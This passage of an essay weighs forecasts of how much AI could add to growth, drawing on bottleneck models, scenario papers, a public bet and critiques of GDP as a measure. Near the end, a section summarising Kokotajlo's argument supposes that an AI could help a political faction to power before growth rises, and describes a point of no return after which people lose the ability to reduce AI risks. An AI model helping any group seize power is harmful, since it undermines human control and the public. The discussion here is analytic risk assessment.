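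Slow adoption could also move much of the growth into the second decade, making the 2040s better than the 2030s. Goldman Sachs's estimate of 1.5 points a year applies to the ten years after most businesses have adopted AI, and Aghion and Bunel note that electricity took about thirty years to show its full effect on productivity. But if AI is like the light bulb in the comparison by Baily and colleagues, the faster growth will end once adoption is complete.

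Spending on AI could raise growth more in the first years than in later ones. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that Gad Levanon expects American GDP to grow by 3% to 4% a year until 2031 if there is no recession, partly because of a boom in building what AI makes possible. According to a figure cited in the same article, AI-related investment added 1.39 points to American growth in the year to September 2026. Investment adds to growth only while it is rising, and imported chips add nothing to American GDP, so a construction boom could provide the extra point for a few years without making it last.

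### Bottlenecks

Suppose an architects' office spends 30% of its hours on drawings and the rest on clients, permits and site visits, and every building needs a fixed amount of each kind of work. If software did the drawings instantly, the staff could spend all their time on the other 70% and finish 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as many buildings. Better drawing software could never raise this gain above 43%, because the drawings would already take no time.

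The same rule applies to a whole economy. If tasks that make up a share s of all costs become free because of AI, and no task can replace another, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − s) times its old level. If s were just under 18%, that would be enough for a gain of 21.5%.

Charles Jones finds a much smaller gain, even with far more automation. In an illustration from his *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), reported by Conversable Economist, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which he counts as half of the economy's inputs. Output could double by the rule for the architects' office, but in Jones's calculation it rises by 19%.

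His figure matches a formula derived by Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is low when more of one task hardly makes up for less of another. If s is one half and σ is 0.2, the exponent is a quarter, and the fourth root of 2 is 1.19.

The two calculations differ in what happens to the people whose work AI takes over. The architects moved on to the remaining tasks, so the office did more of those too. Jones and Tonetti hold the amount of other work constant, so displaced workers add nothing. Output rises only because AI can do an unlimited amount of the automated task, and an office gains little from unlimited drawings if it can't make more site visits.

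The table shows how much output rises when half of the economy's work becomes free. The last column uses the same formula but assumes that all the displaced workers move into the remaining tasks and are as productive there as the people already doing them.

| Elasticity between tasks (σ) | Gain if displaced workers add nothing | Gain if all of them move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
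| 0.2 | 19% | 138% |
| 0.3 | 35% | 169% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 300% |
| 0.6 | 183% | 466% |

The last column is too optimistic, because accountants need time to become electricians and some never will. But over twenty years many people can change occupation, and young people can choose a different one from the start, so the middle column is probably too low for a forecast of that length. Jones's 19% is better understood as the effect of automation before the economy has adjusted to it.

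On these assumptions, if machines took over every desk job in the country and the 19% gain took twenty years to arrive, annual growth would be about 0.9 points higher. So someone can expect AI to have a modest effect on growth without doubting that it will be very capable.

Jones and Tonetti run the same calculation for smaller shares. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so making it free and unlimited adds about 2% to output if σ is 0.5, and less than 1% if σ is 0.3. For cognitive work that makes up a third of GDP, with σ at 0.3, they put the gain at 18%, although their formula gives closer to 19%. The agreement with Jones's other figure is a coincidence, since the smaller share and higher elasticity offset each other.

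Some bottlenecks are institutions. Cowen forecasts half a point of extra growth because hospitals, universities and government offices change slowly, though he said in a talk at Google DeepMind, *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026), that he was "completely willing to accept" very powerful AI. If slow sectors made up half of the economy and gained nothing, the rest would have to grow two points faster to raise total growth by one point. Acemoglu expects slow sectors to hold back growth more as workers move from automated jobs into health care, education and the skilled trades, where AI helps less.

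EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports further limits listed by analysts at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. These include shortages of energy and chips, the time it takes to build data centres, trade conflict, ageing populations and lower immigration.

These limits can change. As everything else gets cheaper, the remaining bottleneck becomes relatively more expensive, and people have more to gain from removing it. A hospital that could treat twice as many patients if a rule changed will lobby to change the rule. Institutional limits are good evidence for a delay of some years, but weaker evidence that growth will stay at 2.5% or 3% for two decades, unless voters want to keep the obstacles.

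### Why one point might be only a stage

In an ordinary economy, adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains, because someone has to operate each machine. If machines could also do the workers' jobs, twice as many machines would produce twice as much. Moll and Imas show that a textbook growth model with this change can produce explosive growth from parameter values that look harmless.

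Such growth also depends on how much capital produces. With full automation, the growth rate is the share of output invested, multiplied by what each dollar of capital produces in a year, minus the share of capital that wears out. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20% of its output, that capital is worth 2.5 years of output, and that 5% of it wears out each year. Growth would then be 20% / 2.5 − 5% = 3% a year, about the same as American GDP growth in normal times. It would be 11% if each dollar of capital produced twice as much, and 27% if it produced four times as much.

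A country could therefore automate all its work and still grow slowly if the robots were expensive. For fast growth, machines must also become very cheap relative to what they produce, or people must invest far more of their income. Both are plausible if robots build robots.

Research might provide the cheaper machines. If AI speeds up research, the research produces better AI, which speeds up research again. Basil Halperin, an economist who has studied the question with Anton Korinek, discusses on the podcast Empiricrafting what determines whether this loop gains or loses strength. One factor is "fishing out", researchers' tendency to find the easy ideas first and leave harder ones for later. Others are how far progress in one industry helps the rest and how much of the research can be automated.

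Jones and Tonetti put both effects into one model. They conclude from American history that growth has depended mainly on moving more tasks to machines. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, at least 87% of later TFP growth in private business would not have happened, however good the existing machines became. In the future, automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation.

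Even so, the acceleration is very slow if automation continues as it has in the past. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13% richer than they would have been without the acceleration. If machines in every industry improve as quickly as computers have, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and becomes infinite around 2060. An average of one extra point a year over twenty years is well above the slower path and well below the faster one.

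These results depend heavily on one uncertain measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks American firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". From the answers, they calculate that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the figure falls to 0.1. The dates depend on this figure, although the argument about bottlenecks does not.

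The blogger Bayesian Investor (2026) objects that bottlenecks slow the economy in this model only because people do the remaining tasks and improve slowly. He argues that the elasticity will matter little once robots can do general physical work as well as a typical person, which he expects around 2030. He predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, with energy as the likely limit. By his reading, Jones and Tonetti expect such robots in the 2040s or later, so most of the disagreement is about when they arrive. A twenty-year forecast made today includes both dates, and even the later one leaves time for growth to rise before the forecast ends.

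Korinek and Donghyun Suh find much higher growth than Jones and Tonetti, although they also assume that tasks are poor substitutes for one another. In their 2024 model, tasks differ in how much computing they require, and machines take over more demanding ones as computing power grows exponentially. If machines can do every task within twenty years, growth rises roughly tenfold to about 18% a year. If they can do so within five years, growth is only slightly faster, with output doubling every four years. Wages fall by about 85% once automation passes a certain threshold, because people then compete directly with cheap machines.

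In another version, there is no hardest task, so people always have something left to do, and the economy continues much as before. Ball's forecast also depended on whether machines can do everything or only almost everything.

In Epoch AI's GATE model, growth becomes fast well before full automation. Investors put money into computing power, which trains better AI, which automates more tasks and produces more money to invest. On the default settings, growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of useful tasks, although growth above 30% requires automating 50% to 70% of them. The default value for substitution corresponds to a σ of about 0.6, the last row of the table above, where automation brings about ten times as much gain as at Jones's 0.2. Cunningham also quotes growth of 12% at 40% automation, presumably with stronger bottlenecks.

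GATE is a poor guide to dates, however. It models an economy in which a planner invests optimally, and it implies that the world should have spent about $25 trillion on AI in 2025, far more than it did. Ege Erdil, its lead author, said that he did not personally expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. He put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

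### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, September 2026), published for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, describes three possible paths to 2030. The results depend on how many cognitive tasks AI affects, how widely people use it, how much it saves per task, and whether it replaces workers or helps them. The table shows each result and how long an extra percentage point of growth a year would take to produce the same gain.

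| Scenario | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Time needed with one extra point a year |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | under 2 years |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | 8 years |
| Extreme | 32% higher | 28 years |

In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a point to growth by 2030. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and GDP grows by 15% a year. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages for cognitive work are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while other wages are 34% higher.

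Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so the extreme one is not a forecast. Charles Jones co-wrote both this paper and the essay in which automating all cognitive labour adds 19%, yet in this paper automating less than half of it adds 32%. The scenarios use a σ of 0.5 instead of 0.2, let displaced workers find other jobs, and allow the capital stock to grow. Assumptions about the rest of the economy can therefore change a forecast substantially, even when assumptions about what AI can do stay the same.

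The scenarios also give little support to runaway research, at least before 2030. Even in the extreme case, faster research adds well under 1% to output per hour, because researchers still need people to do physical work. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation strengthen each other. It also leaves out advances in robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030.

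### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that an explosion in what AI can do is already happening, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. They argue that it requires all of the following:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
3. Someone can afford to buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
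4. AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

The second condition fails if the Baumol effect is strong and people spend most of their money on land, messy jobs that machines handle badly, or services they want from a person. The third is a problem for forecasts like Korinek and Suh's, since workers who have lost 85% of their wages can't buy much. The owners of the machines could spend or invest the money instead, but they would have to do so quickly. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios leave out this possible shortage of demand.

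Jones gives a reason to take the fourth condition seriously. When every link in an economy matters, damage to one can cause large losses, and someone could use AI to attack a link such as the financial system. The bottlenecks that slow AI's benefits could therefore make its harms arrive sooner.

The five conditions for fast growth are more likely to hold together than they would be if they were independent, in which case a 70% chance of each would give about a 17% chance of all five. AI that could quickly automate the whole economy, for example, could almost certainly automate research too. The fifth condition would be necessary for fast growth to last, but it may not be necessary for a short burst, since the extreme Anthropic scenario reaches 15% a year with hardly any help from research.

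Moll and Imas, two of the most prominent critics of explosive growth, consider more than one extra point of growth reasonable. Their baseline is 4% to 5% a year, though they say that the uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast. Fifteen years at 4.5% would leave a country about 44% richer than fifteen years at 2%.

None of these models gives a reason for growth to settle at one extra point. In the task estimates, growth speeds up while firms adopt AI and then slows down. In the models with feedback, it keeps rising until something blocks it. An average of one extra point over twenty years could come from either pattern, or from a strong decade and a weak one. I would be surprised if the yearly figures looked anything like a steady extra point, though assuming one simplifies the arithmetic.

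### What people expect

The Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked a panel of economists, most of them in Europe, whether the use of AI over the next ten years would lead to a "substantial increase" in the growth of income per person in the United States and Western Europe over the following two decades. Judging by the comments, the survey appears to date from the early days of large language models.

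Nicholas Bloom of Stanford wrote that growth had been slowing since the 1950s, despite many amazing inventions, and that ten years was far too short a time for any big invention to change GDP. Olivier Blanchard of the Peterson Institute noted that apparent breakthroughs do not always raise measured total factor productivity. Rick van der Ploeg of Oxford was more hopeful and expected AI to create new possibilities as well as replace existing work.

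The panelists did not all read the question the same way. John Vickers of Oxford assumed that "increase" meant compared with a world without AI. Jan Eeckhout of UPF Barcelona was certain that AI would increase growth in that sense, but uncertain whether growth would be higher than in past decades. Bloom and Eeckhout could both be right if, for example, growth would otherwise have slowed to 1% and AI added a full point, leaving it at 2%.

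The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, is the source of the median forecast of 2.5% growth. It attributes most of the disagreement among experts to different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less to different beliefs about how quickly AI will improve. News of better models should therefore do little to reduce this disagreement. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the gap between economists and people in AI mainly to different views on bottlenecks. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups may start from different assumptions, since they remain far apart even when they have an incentive to agree.

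According to EconoTimes, the institute also found that about 80% of each group it surveyed thought the world would change little between 2026 and the end of 2030. The question was about the world in general, and someone who expected an extra point of growth a year could easily have agreed, since four years of it would make a country only 4% richer. In the same report, Jack Clark of Anthropic argues that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030, about a third more than today, though he calls the prospect outlandish.

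People seem to expect more from AI when asked about its abilities than when asked about growth. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI would be able to do, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. They put the median answers into their model, which produced a gain of about 8% in GDP by 2030, or roughly two extra points a year. When the Forecasting Research Institute's survey asked the general public directly about GDP, they expected growth of only 2.5%. Either people underestimate what their beliefs about AI imply, or the model leaves out obstacles that people have in mind.

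### The bet on growth until 2033

Some of the people in this dispute have bet money on it. Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill, among others, agreed the bet on the social network X in August 2026, and *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms. The fast-growth side wins if American real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak, defined as the highest level in any quarter up to one year earlier. A mere recovery from a recession would not count, because if incomes had just fallen by 5%, they would have to rise by about 21% within a year.

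| Fast growth | Stake | No fast growth | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

At four-to-one odds, the bet is fair if the chance of such growth is 20%. The two sides use official figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The bet ends as soon as one quarter qualifies, or in early 2034 if none does. If a result falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, the two sides wait for the bureau's third estimate, and later revisions don't affect the outcome. Payments rise with consumer prices. If MacAskill wins, Moll gives the money to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks. If official statistics ever count AI systems as part of the population, the two sides will still divide GDP by the number of humans.

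In November, EconoTimes reported somewhat different terms, citing the economist Arnold Kling. In that account, Moll would lose $80,000 or win $20,000, Dwarkesh Patel has joined MacAskill's side, and the economist Robin Hanson has joined Moll's. The odds are the same, so the bet may have grown since August.

The bet covers only the next seven years, so both sides could agree that AI will transform the economy by 2045. Moll would win if growth stayed at 2%, or if AI added exactly one percentage point or ten.

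## Could GDP miss a transformation?

Moll could win the bet on growth even if AI had transformed the world by 2033, because the outcome depends only on real GDP per person. Whether this could happen depends on how statisticians combine the output of millions of goods and services into one number.

Real GDP growth is an average of the growth in output of each good, weighted by that good's share of spending. For an economy with two goods, the formula is:

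growth = (share of good 1 × growth of good 1) + (share of good 2 × growth of good 2)

In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Philip Trammell (2026) gives the example of a good that accounts for 20% of spending. Producing 1% more of it adds 0.2% to GDP. Statisticians update these shares as prices and spending change, a method called chain-weighting.

Suppose an economy produces translations and everything else. Output of everything else grows by 2% a year at constant prices. The number of translations doubles every year while their price halves, so people always spend the same amount on them, which at the start is 1.2% of all spending.

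| Year | Translations (start = 1) | Translations' share of spending | Measured growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 20 | about 1 million | 0.8% | 2.8% |

In the first year, translations contribute 1.2% × 100% = 1.2 points and everything else contributes 98.8% × 2%, or almost 2 points. (American statisticians average the results from old and new prices, which would reduce the contribution of translations by about a quarter.) Growth averages 3% over the twenty years, so this country gets the extra point, all of it from one product whose output has grown about a millionfold.

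If the price of a translation fell by three-quarters each year instead of by half, spending on translations would halve every year. After five years, translations would add only about 0.03 points to growth, even though their number was still doubling.

Keeping the original prices would be worse. At those prices, the economy in the table would be more than 12,000 times as large after twenty years, although people would have little more than a vast supply of translations. Trammell makes the same point with an ocean that turns into orange juice, since free juice for everyone at the beach would not mean that the economy had exploded. Something very cheap should usually get a low weight, because one more unit of it is worth very little to anyone.

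### Free goods and steady growth

Trammell, a researcher at Epoch AI, thinks economists could in principle fix the commonly cited flaws in GDP, such as its omission of free services, home cooking and health. His deeper objection is that real GDP measures living standards consistently only if everyone has the same tastes and spends the same fraction of their income on each good however rich they become. But the fraction of income spent on food falls from nearly all of it for someone who is starving to almost none for a billionaire.

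He imagines an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5% a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by 1% a year. People have as much food as before and music too, but extra food is worth less and less, so music takes up more and more of their spending. GDP growth therefore falls from 5% towards 1%. If the music later disappeared, GDP would be lower than if nobody had ever invented quartets, although people would have the same amount of food in both cases.

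In another of Trammell's models, every good eventually becomes free and yet GDP growth never speeds up. He numbers the goods in the order in which this happens and assumes that productivity in making good n at time t is:

productivity = 1 / (n − t)

As t approaches n, productivity becomes infinite, like output in a strict economic singularity. People can get only so much satisfaction from any one good, so once it is free they take all they want and spend their money on the goods that come next. A good's share of spending is therefore tiny while it is new and expensive, rises as it gets cheaper, and shrinks again when it costs almost nothing. In this model, a good's share of spending multiplied by its productivity growth rate is the same for every good that people pay for. GDP therefore grows at a constant rate, even though each good has its own singularity.

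Trammell's real-world example is *The Canterbury Tales*. Anyone can open as many digital copies as they like, so the supply is already effectively infinite, but readers spend their money on new books.

In this model, GDP growth would still rise if progress sped up for every good. The annual growth rate is 4 divided by the number of years a good takes to go from its first sale to being free, so 2% growth corresponds to 200 years. If AI cut this time to 133 years for every good, growth would rise to 3%, and at 20 years it would be about 20%. GDP would miss faster progress only if AI also changed the mix of goods, for example by adding many new ones whose output grew slowly. Trammell thinks this could happen, partly because researchers who divide their time among more products may improve each one more slowly.

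*Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2023) shows that a constant flow of new goods can produce steady GDP growth even if no quantity, quality or variety grows exponentially. This could explain why America's growth stayed at a steady 2% through so many inventions.

These models show that radical change can happen alongside modest growth, but they don't show that this is likely. Trammell's central estimate is that growth will peak at about ten times its present rate. He also thinks growth could be slower than today's even after machines have automated everything.

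GDP can also exaggerate progress. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell described an economy whose only product is horses. Its GDP could grow without limit as it produced more horses, but no number of horses would give people what a middle-class American has now.

Trammell accepts that GDP is a good guide to which of today's countries are better off, since they can all buy much the same goods. But asking what AI will add means comparing two possible versions of the same country in 2046, which might have very different goods. He argues that GDP is a poor guide to which of two such futures is better. If he is right, we can be more confident about what the 21% gap between Germany and the United States means than about what a 21.5% gain from AI would mean.

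### An AI economy that grew 28-fold in a year

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) treat American AI as an island that imports electricity and labour and exports the output of its models. They estimate that the island's GDP was about $250 billion in 2025, similar to the revenue of American airlines and a little under 1% of US GDP. At current prices, it grew by about 145% that year. After adjusting for quality, they estimate that it grew by about 2,600% in each of 2024 and 2025.

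One estimate of spending on computing starts with the electricity that data centres use, converts it into hours of computing on each type of chip, and multiplies the hours by rental prices. The result is $219 billion in 2025, up from $90 billion in 2024. There is little data on how companies divide their computing, so the estimate assumes that half goes to running models for users and half to research and training new models.

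| American AI in 2025 | Compared with 2024 |
|---|---|
| Spending on computing | 2.4 times |
| Physical computing capacity | 3.1 times |
| Output for users, adjusted for quality | 39 times |
| Research and training, adjusted for quality | 9 times |
| The two combined | 24 times |
| GDP of the AI economy, adjusted for quality | 28 times |

Most of the increase comes from falling prices. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a word. For models that score equally well on tests, the price per token falls by about 97% a year, so a dollar buys 35 times as many tokens. Answers also become 2.2 times as long each year, which reduces the gain to about 16 times. Spending rose 2.4 times, which brings the total increase to about 39 times.

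Computing capacity for research and training tripled, and better methods made each unit almost three times as effective. The final figure is higher than the combined one because Korinek and McKelvey subtract electricity and labour as imports, and these grew much more slowly than output.

Almost none of this appears in national GDP. When a bank pays for an AI model, statisticians treat the cost as an input to banking and subtract it to avoid counting it twice. Prices also fall almost as fast as output rises, so AI's share of spending remains small. Official price indexes probably miss much of this price decline. Korinek and McKelvey say that statistical agencies are cautious in adjusting prices for quality, and that even a decline of 20% to 30% a year counts as an outlier.

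They calculate that American growth would have been at most two percentage points higher in 2024 and four points higher in 2025 if all the improvement in quality had gone directly into final products. The estimate is also very sensitive to the choice of prices. By a rough calculation, the AI economy's growth in 2025 would have added about nine points to GDP at 2024 prices but less than one at 2025 prices. When a price falls by 94% in a year, no way of averaging the two is very reliable.

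The quality adjustment also relies on test scores, which may not reflect what people gain. In Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026), Taylor points out that extra speed and power may be worth a lot to users up to a point and much less beyond it. Someone who uses AI to write a birthday message does not get 16 times the benefit from a model that costs one-sixteenth as much.

Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge this problem and do not claim that mismeasurement of AI already changes headline GDP much. They accept earlier findings that the statistics missed some of the internet's value, but too little to explain the productivity slowdown. They expect AI to be different because it could replace workers, whereas the gains from computers and the internet were limited by the people who had to use them. Once AI competed with human workers instead of last year's models, its price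 might stop falling so fast, and its growth could then show up in GDP quite suddenly.

Goldman Sachs has a smaller estimate of what the statistics miss. According to Fortune (2025), the bank calculated that AI had added $160 billion to "true GDP" since 2022, most of which official figures did not show. The full $160 billion is about half of one per cent of GDP, or roughly 0.2 percentage points of growth a year. Even if statisticians counted all of it, it would be only a fifth of the extra point.

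### What users get without paying

Someone who would have paid $50 a month for a chatbot but uses a free version gains $50 a month of value that doesn't show up in any sale. Economists call the gap between what people would pay and what they do pay consumer surplus. To estimate it, they ask how much people would have to be paid to give something up.

Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson used this method for generative AI and found that American users would want $98 on average to go without it for a month. Across about 82 million users, they estimated the total benefit at $97 billion for 2024. That is about a third of one per cent of GDP, and much more than Americans paid for these tools. Such answers are only approximate, and many people would find it hard to name a price for something they have used for a year or two.

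For benefits like these to add a percentage point of growth a year that GDP misses for twenty years, they would have to increase each year by about 1% of GDP, which is around three times their total value in 2024. This is conceivable if AI provides free medical advice or private lessons that people now pay for or go without. Forecasters have mostly ignored this possibility. Of the fourteen growth forecasts that Cunningham tabulates, thirteen do not discuss consumer surplus, and the Penn Wharton forecast also leaves out improvements in quality.

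Economists can try to measure well-being without GDP. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) infer it from how much people will pay to reduce their risk of dying, since people with better lives have more to lose. By this method, the lifetime well-being of Americans may have increased more than fivefold since 1940, while conventional calculations give roughly a doubling. But if the correct interest rate is four percentage points higher than the one they use, the same method implies that lifetime well-being has fallen by more than half. Because the result depends so heavily on the interest rate, the method can't yet replace GDP, though it does show how much GDP might be missing.

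Adair Turner, a former head of Britain's financial regulator, expects AI to change people's lives a lot but have little effect on growth. In a column in Gulf Times, he writes: "The more powerful a technology, the more rapidly it disappears from measured GDP." He imagines a drug in 2070 that gives everyone a hundred years of perfect health. If automated factories made it with cheap fusion power, it would account for almost none of world GDP. A real example is Google DeepMind's database of protein structures, which should make drug research faster and cheaper. Once a drug's patent expires, its price falls towards the cost of making it, and so does its contribution to GDP.

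Turner is right about the drug's eventual share of spending, but growth figures would include part of its effect earlier. If the drug first sold at a high price, real GDP would rise as the price fell and more people bought it. GDP would miss most of the benefit only if the drug was almost free from the start, as many AI services are.

He also argues that much of what AI does will bring no net benefit. A lawyer can use AI to search every precedent, but if the other side's lawyer does the same, neither gains a lasting advantage. The same is true of companies that all use AI to target their advertising. This effect works in the opposite direction to consumer surplus, because the work takes skill and computing power but leaves people no better off. In law and marketing, a modest growth figure may therefore fairly describe what very capable AI has achieved.

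Research can have the same problem. Work by the economist James Bessen, which Trammell described to Epoch AI, suggests that companies' research increasingly takes business from rivals instead of adding to total output. AI that speeds up this kind of research would help each company keep up with the others but do little for the economy as a whole.

### New theorems and ordinary growth

In autumn 2026, AI systems settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades. Yet American output per hour grew by an unremarkable 2.4% over the year to the third quarter.

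These facts are consistent because proofs aren't sold, and national accountants generally value research at what it costs to produce. A theorem that AI proves in an afternoon therefore adds less to GDP than it would if a team of professors had spent ten years proving it. The theorem might lead to better products later, but much of pure mathematics never does.

Results in biology are closer to products people can buy. Import AI, the newsletter of Anthropic's Jack Clark, reports that the research organisation Biohub used its AI models to design proteins that attach to five targets in cancer and immunology research. In the lab, 36% to 88% of the smaller designs worked, depending on the target. The first stage of the search for a treatment can now take hours or days. Clinical trials still take years, and GDP will not include any resulting medicine until someone sells it.

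Clark cannot reconcile what AI can do with an economy that stays normal, and compares watching the data to watching a film in which swimmers do not know there is a shark in the water. A reader replied that GDP is a trailing indicator, which shows only that the shark has already bitten your leg off, but that it is still useful for checking whether a predicted upheaval has happened. That is a fair defence of GDP as a record, but GDP is little help to anyone who needs a warning.

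### Power before growth

Kokotajlo argues against relying on GDP in his 2020 essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and thinks it could come years before growth speeds up.

GDP could miss a transformation partly because of cost. To speed up the whole economy, AI must be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and companies must design products and build factories. A single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive for most jobs, but it might be enough to guide a political faction to power. Rival governments might also keep their best systems secret, so the technology would affect the balance of power without reaching the market.

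Kokotajlo's historical precedent for a transformation that GDP misses is European conquest. By 1700, Europeans ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output did not really pick up until around 1850. The precedent is weaker for Asia, since Britain conquered most of India after 1750 and never ruled China. Kokotajlo also warns against relying heavily on such analogies. Still, people in Mexico in 1521 could have learned nothing about their future from the growth rate of the world economy.

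He proposes watching other things in the period before the point of no return:

- whether smaller AI failures give people a chance to learn before a catastrophe
- whether the most powerful systems differ from one another or are copies of the same model
- how worried people are about the risks
- whether a few projects or many have the most advanced AI
- how strange and fast-moving the world has become

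No official statistic measures any of these. Kokotajlo admits that his definition is imprecise, but he prefers it to an exact measure of something less important. He also says that the point of no return could come after growth speeds up, so he argues only that GDP is an unreliable warning.

In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell suggests a more measurable sign, the share of a product's price that goes to workers. Economists can trace each dollar of the price back through the suppliers and calculate how much goes to workers and how much to owners of capital. If workers' share fell to zero, machines could go on making the product without anyone's help. This would matter a great deal for military drones, because a government that no longer needed its people to produce weapons could suppress those people more easily. For semiconductors, the split has long been about half and half. But the detailed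 figures come out only every five years, so this measure could also give a late warning.

In a post on Windows on Theory, Barak replies to critics of GDP that AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution would show up in GDP too, even if many of its effects did not. He points out that other measures of progress, such as an expanded index of human development for the United States and Japan, tend to move at least loosely with GDP.

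Trammell would answer that this correlation comes from a single history and might not hold in a future with very different goods. But in his own model, a general speed-up in progress would raise growth, which partly supports Barak. GDP could permanently miss a transformation only if AI mainly produced things that were free from the start, or new goods whose output grew slowly.

Barak's argument is weaker over twenty years. The Industrial Revolution showed up in GDP, but so slowly that even perfect data in 1780 would have shown almost nothing unusual. AI is spreading faster than steam engines did, so its effect on GDP should appear sooner, but power could still change hands before then.

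Trammell tentatively accepts real GDP growth for a different purpose, as a guide to how fast the world will seem to be changing, if people give attention to things roughly in proportion to what they spend on them.

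## What would the extra point change in practice?

Whatever GDP leaves out, it covers most of what governments tax, so the extra point would have a direct effect on public debt. Economists measure debt as a share of GDP, because a larger economy can support a larger debt. The ratio changes each year by roughly this rule:

change in debt ratio = (interest rate − growth rate) × debt ratio + primary deficit

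The primary deficit is government spending, excluding interest, minus revenue, as a share of GDP. The growth rate here is for total GDP, and both it and the interest rate include inflation. When growth is higher than the interest rate, GDP grows faster than interest adds to old debts, so the ratio of debt to GDP can fall even while the government is still borrowing.

The United States owes almost $31 trillion, about as much as it produces in a year. In *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget forecasts for Congress, projects primary deficits, which exclude interest, of $8.3 trillion from 2027 to 2036, or roughly 2% of GDP. With interest, the deficits for those years total $24.4 trillion, according to CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget*.

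Suppose debt starts at 100% of GDP, the primary deficit is 2% of GDP, and the interest and growth rates are both 4%. Interest and growth cancel out, so debt rises by two points a year and reaches 140% of GDP after twenty years. This is close to CBO's projection of 144% (Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, *CBO's February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook*, 2026).

With the extra point, the economy grows by 5% a year. The extra growth lowers the ratio of debt to GDP by about one point a year while the primary deficit raises it by two, so debt reaches 119% of GDP after twenty years instead of 140%. If growth then returns to 4%, the ratio starts rising by two points a year again, about ten years behind its old path.

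That result assumes that government spending grows as fast as GDP. If spending stayed on its old path in dollars while tax revenue grew with the economy, debt would fall to 84%. The actual result would probably be somewhere between the two. A fighter jet doesn't have to cost more just because Americans are richer, but new Social Security pensions rise with average wages, and the government has to pay its nurses and soldiers enough to keep them.

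Over a decade, a few political decisions could lower debt as much as the extra point would, or cancel out its effect. If spending grew in line with GDP, the extra point would lower debt in 2036 from 120% of GDP to 110%. CBO calculates that holding spending other than interest to its average from 1970 to 2019 would lower it to 106%. But the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget estimated in February that debt would reach 131% if the Supreme Court ruled many recent tariffs illegal and Congress made temporary tax cuts and larger health insurance subsidies permanent.

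### How much extra growth would stabilise the debt?

On Windows on Theory, Barak writes that 1.2 points of extra growth would make American public finances sustainable without higher taxes or lower spending. CBO's scenarios imply a smaller number, so they are probably not the source of Barak's. In May 2025, CBO's *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios* compared several possible economies with a baseline in which debt reached 156% of GDP in 2055. According to a summary quoted in *Claims about debt and productivity growth* (2025), a post on Marginal Revolution, productivity growth half a point above CBO's forecast for three decades would have stabilised the debt-to-GDP ratio.

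The half-point figure is out of date because it leaves out the 2025 tax law. CBO's baseline projection for federal debt has since risen to 175% of GDP in 2056. The half point also seems to refer to TFP growth, the measure CBO (2025) uses in its chart of these scenarios. Aghion and Bunel estimate that half a point of TFP growth adds about three-quarters of a point to growth in output per hour in the long run.

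Barak's figure is reasonable as arithmetic. In the example above, 1.2 extra points would leave debt at 100% of GDP after twenty years if about 60% of government spending kept pace with the larger economy. One extra point would do the same if about 45% kept pace. Both results assume constant interest rates.

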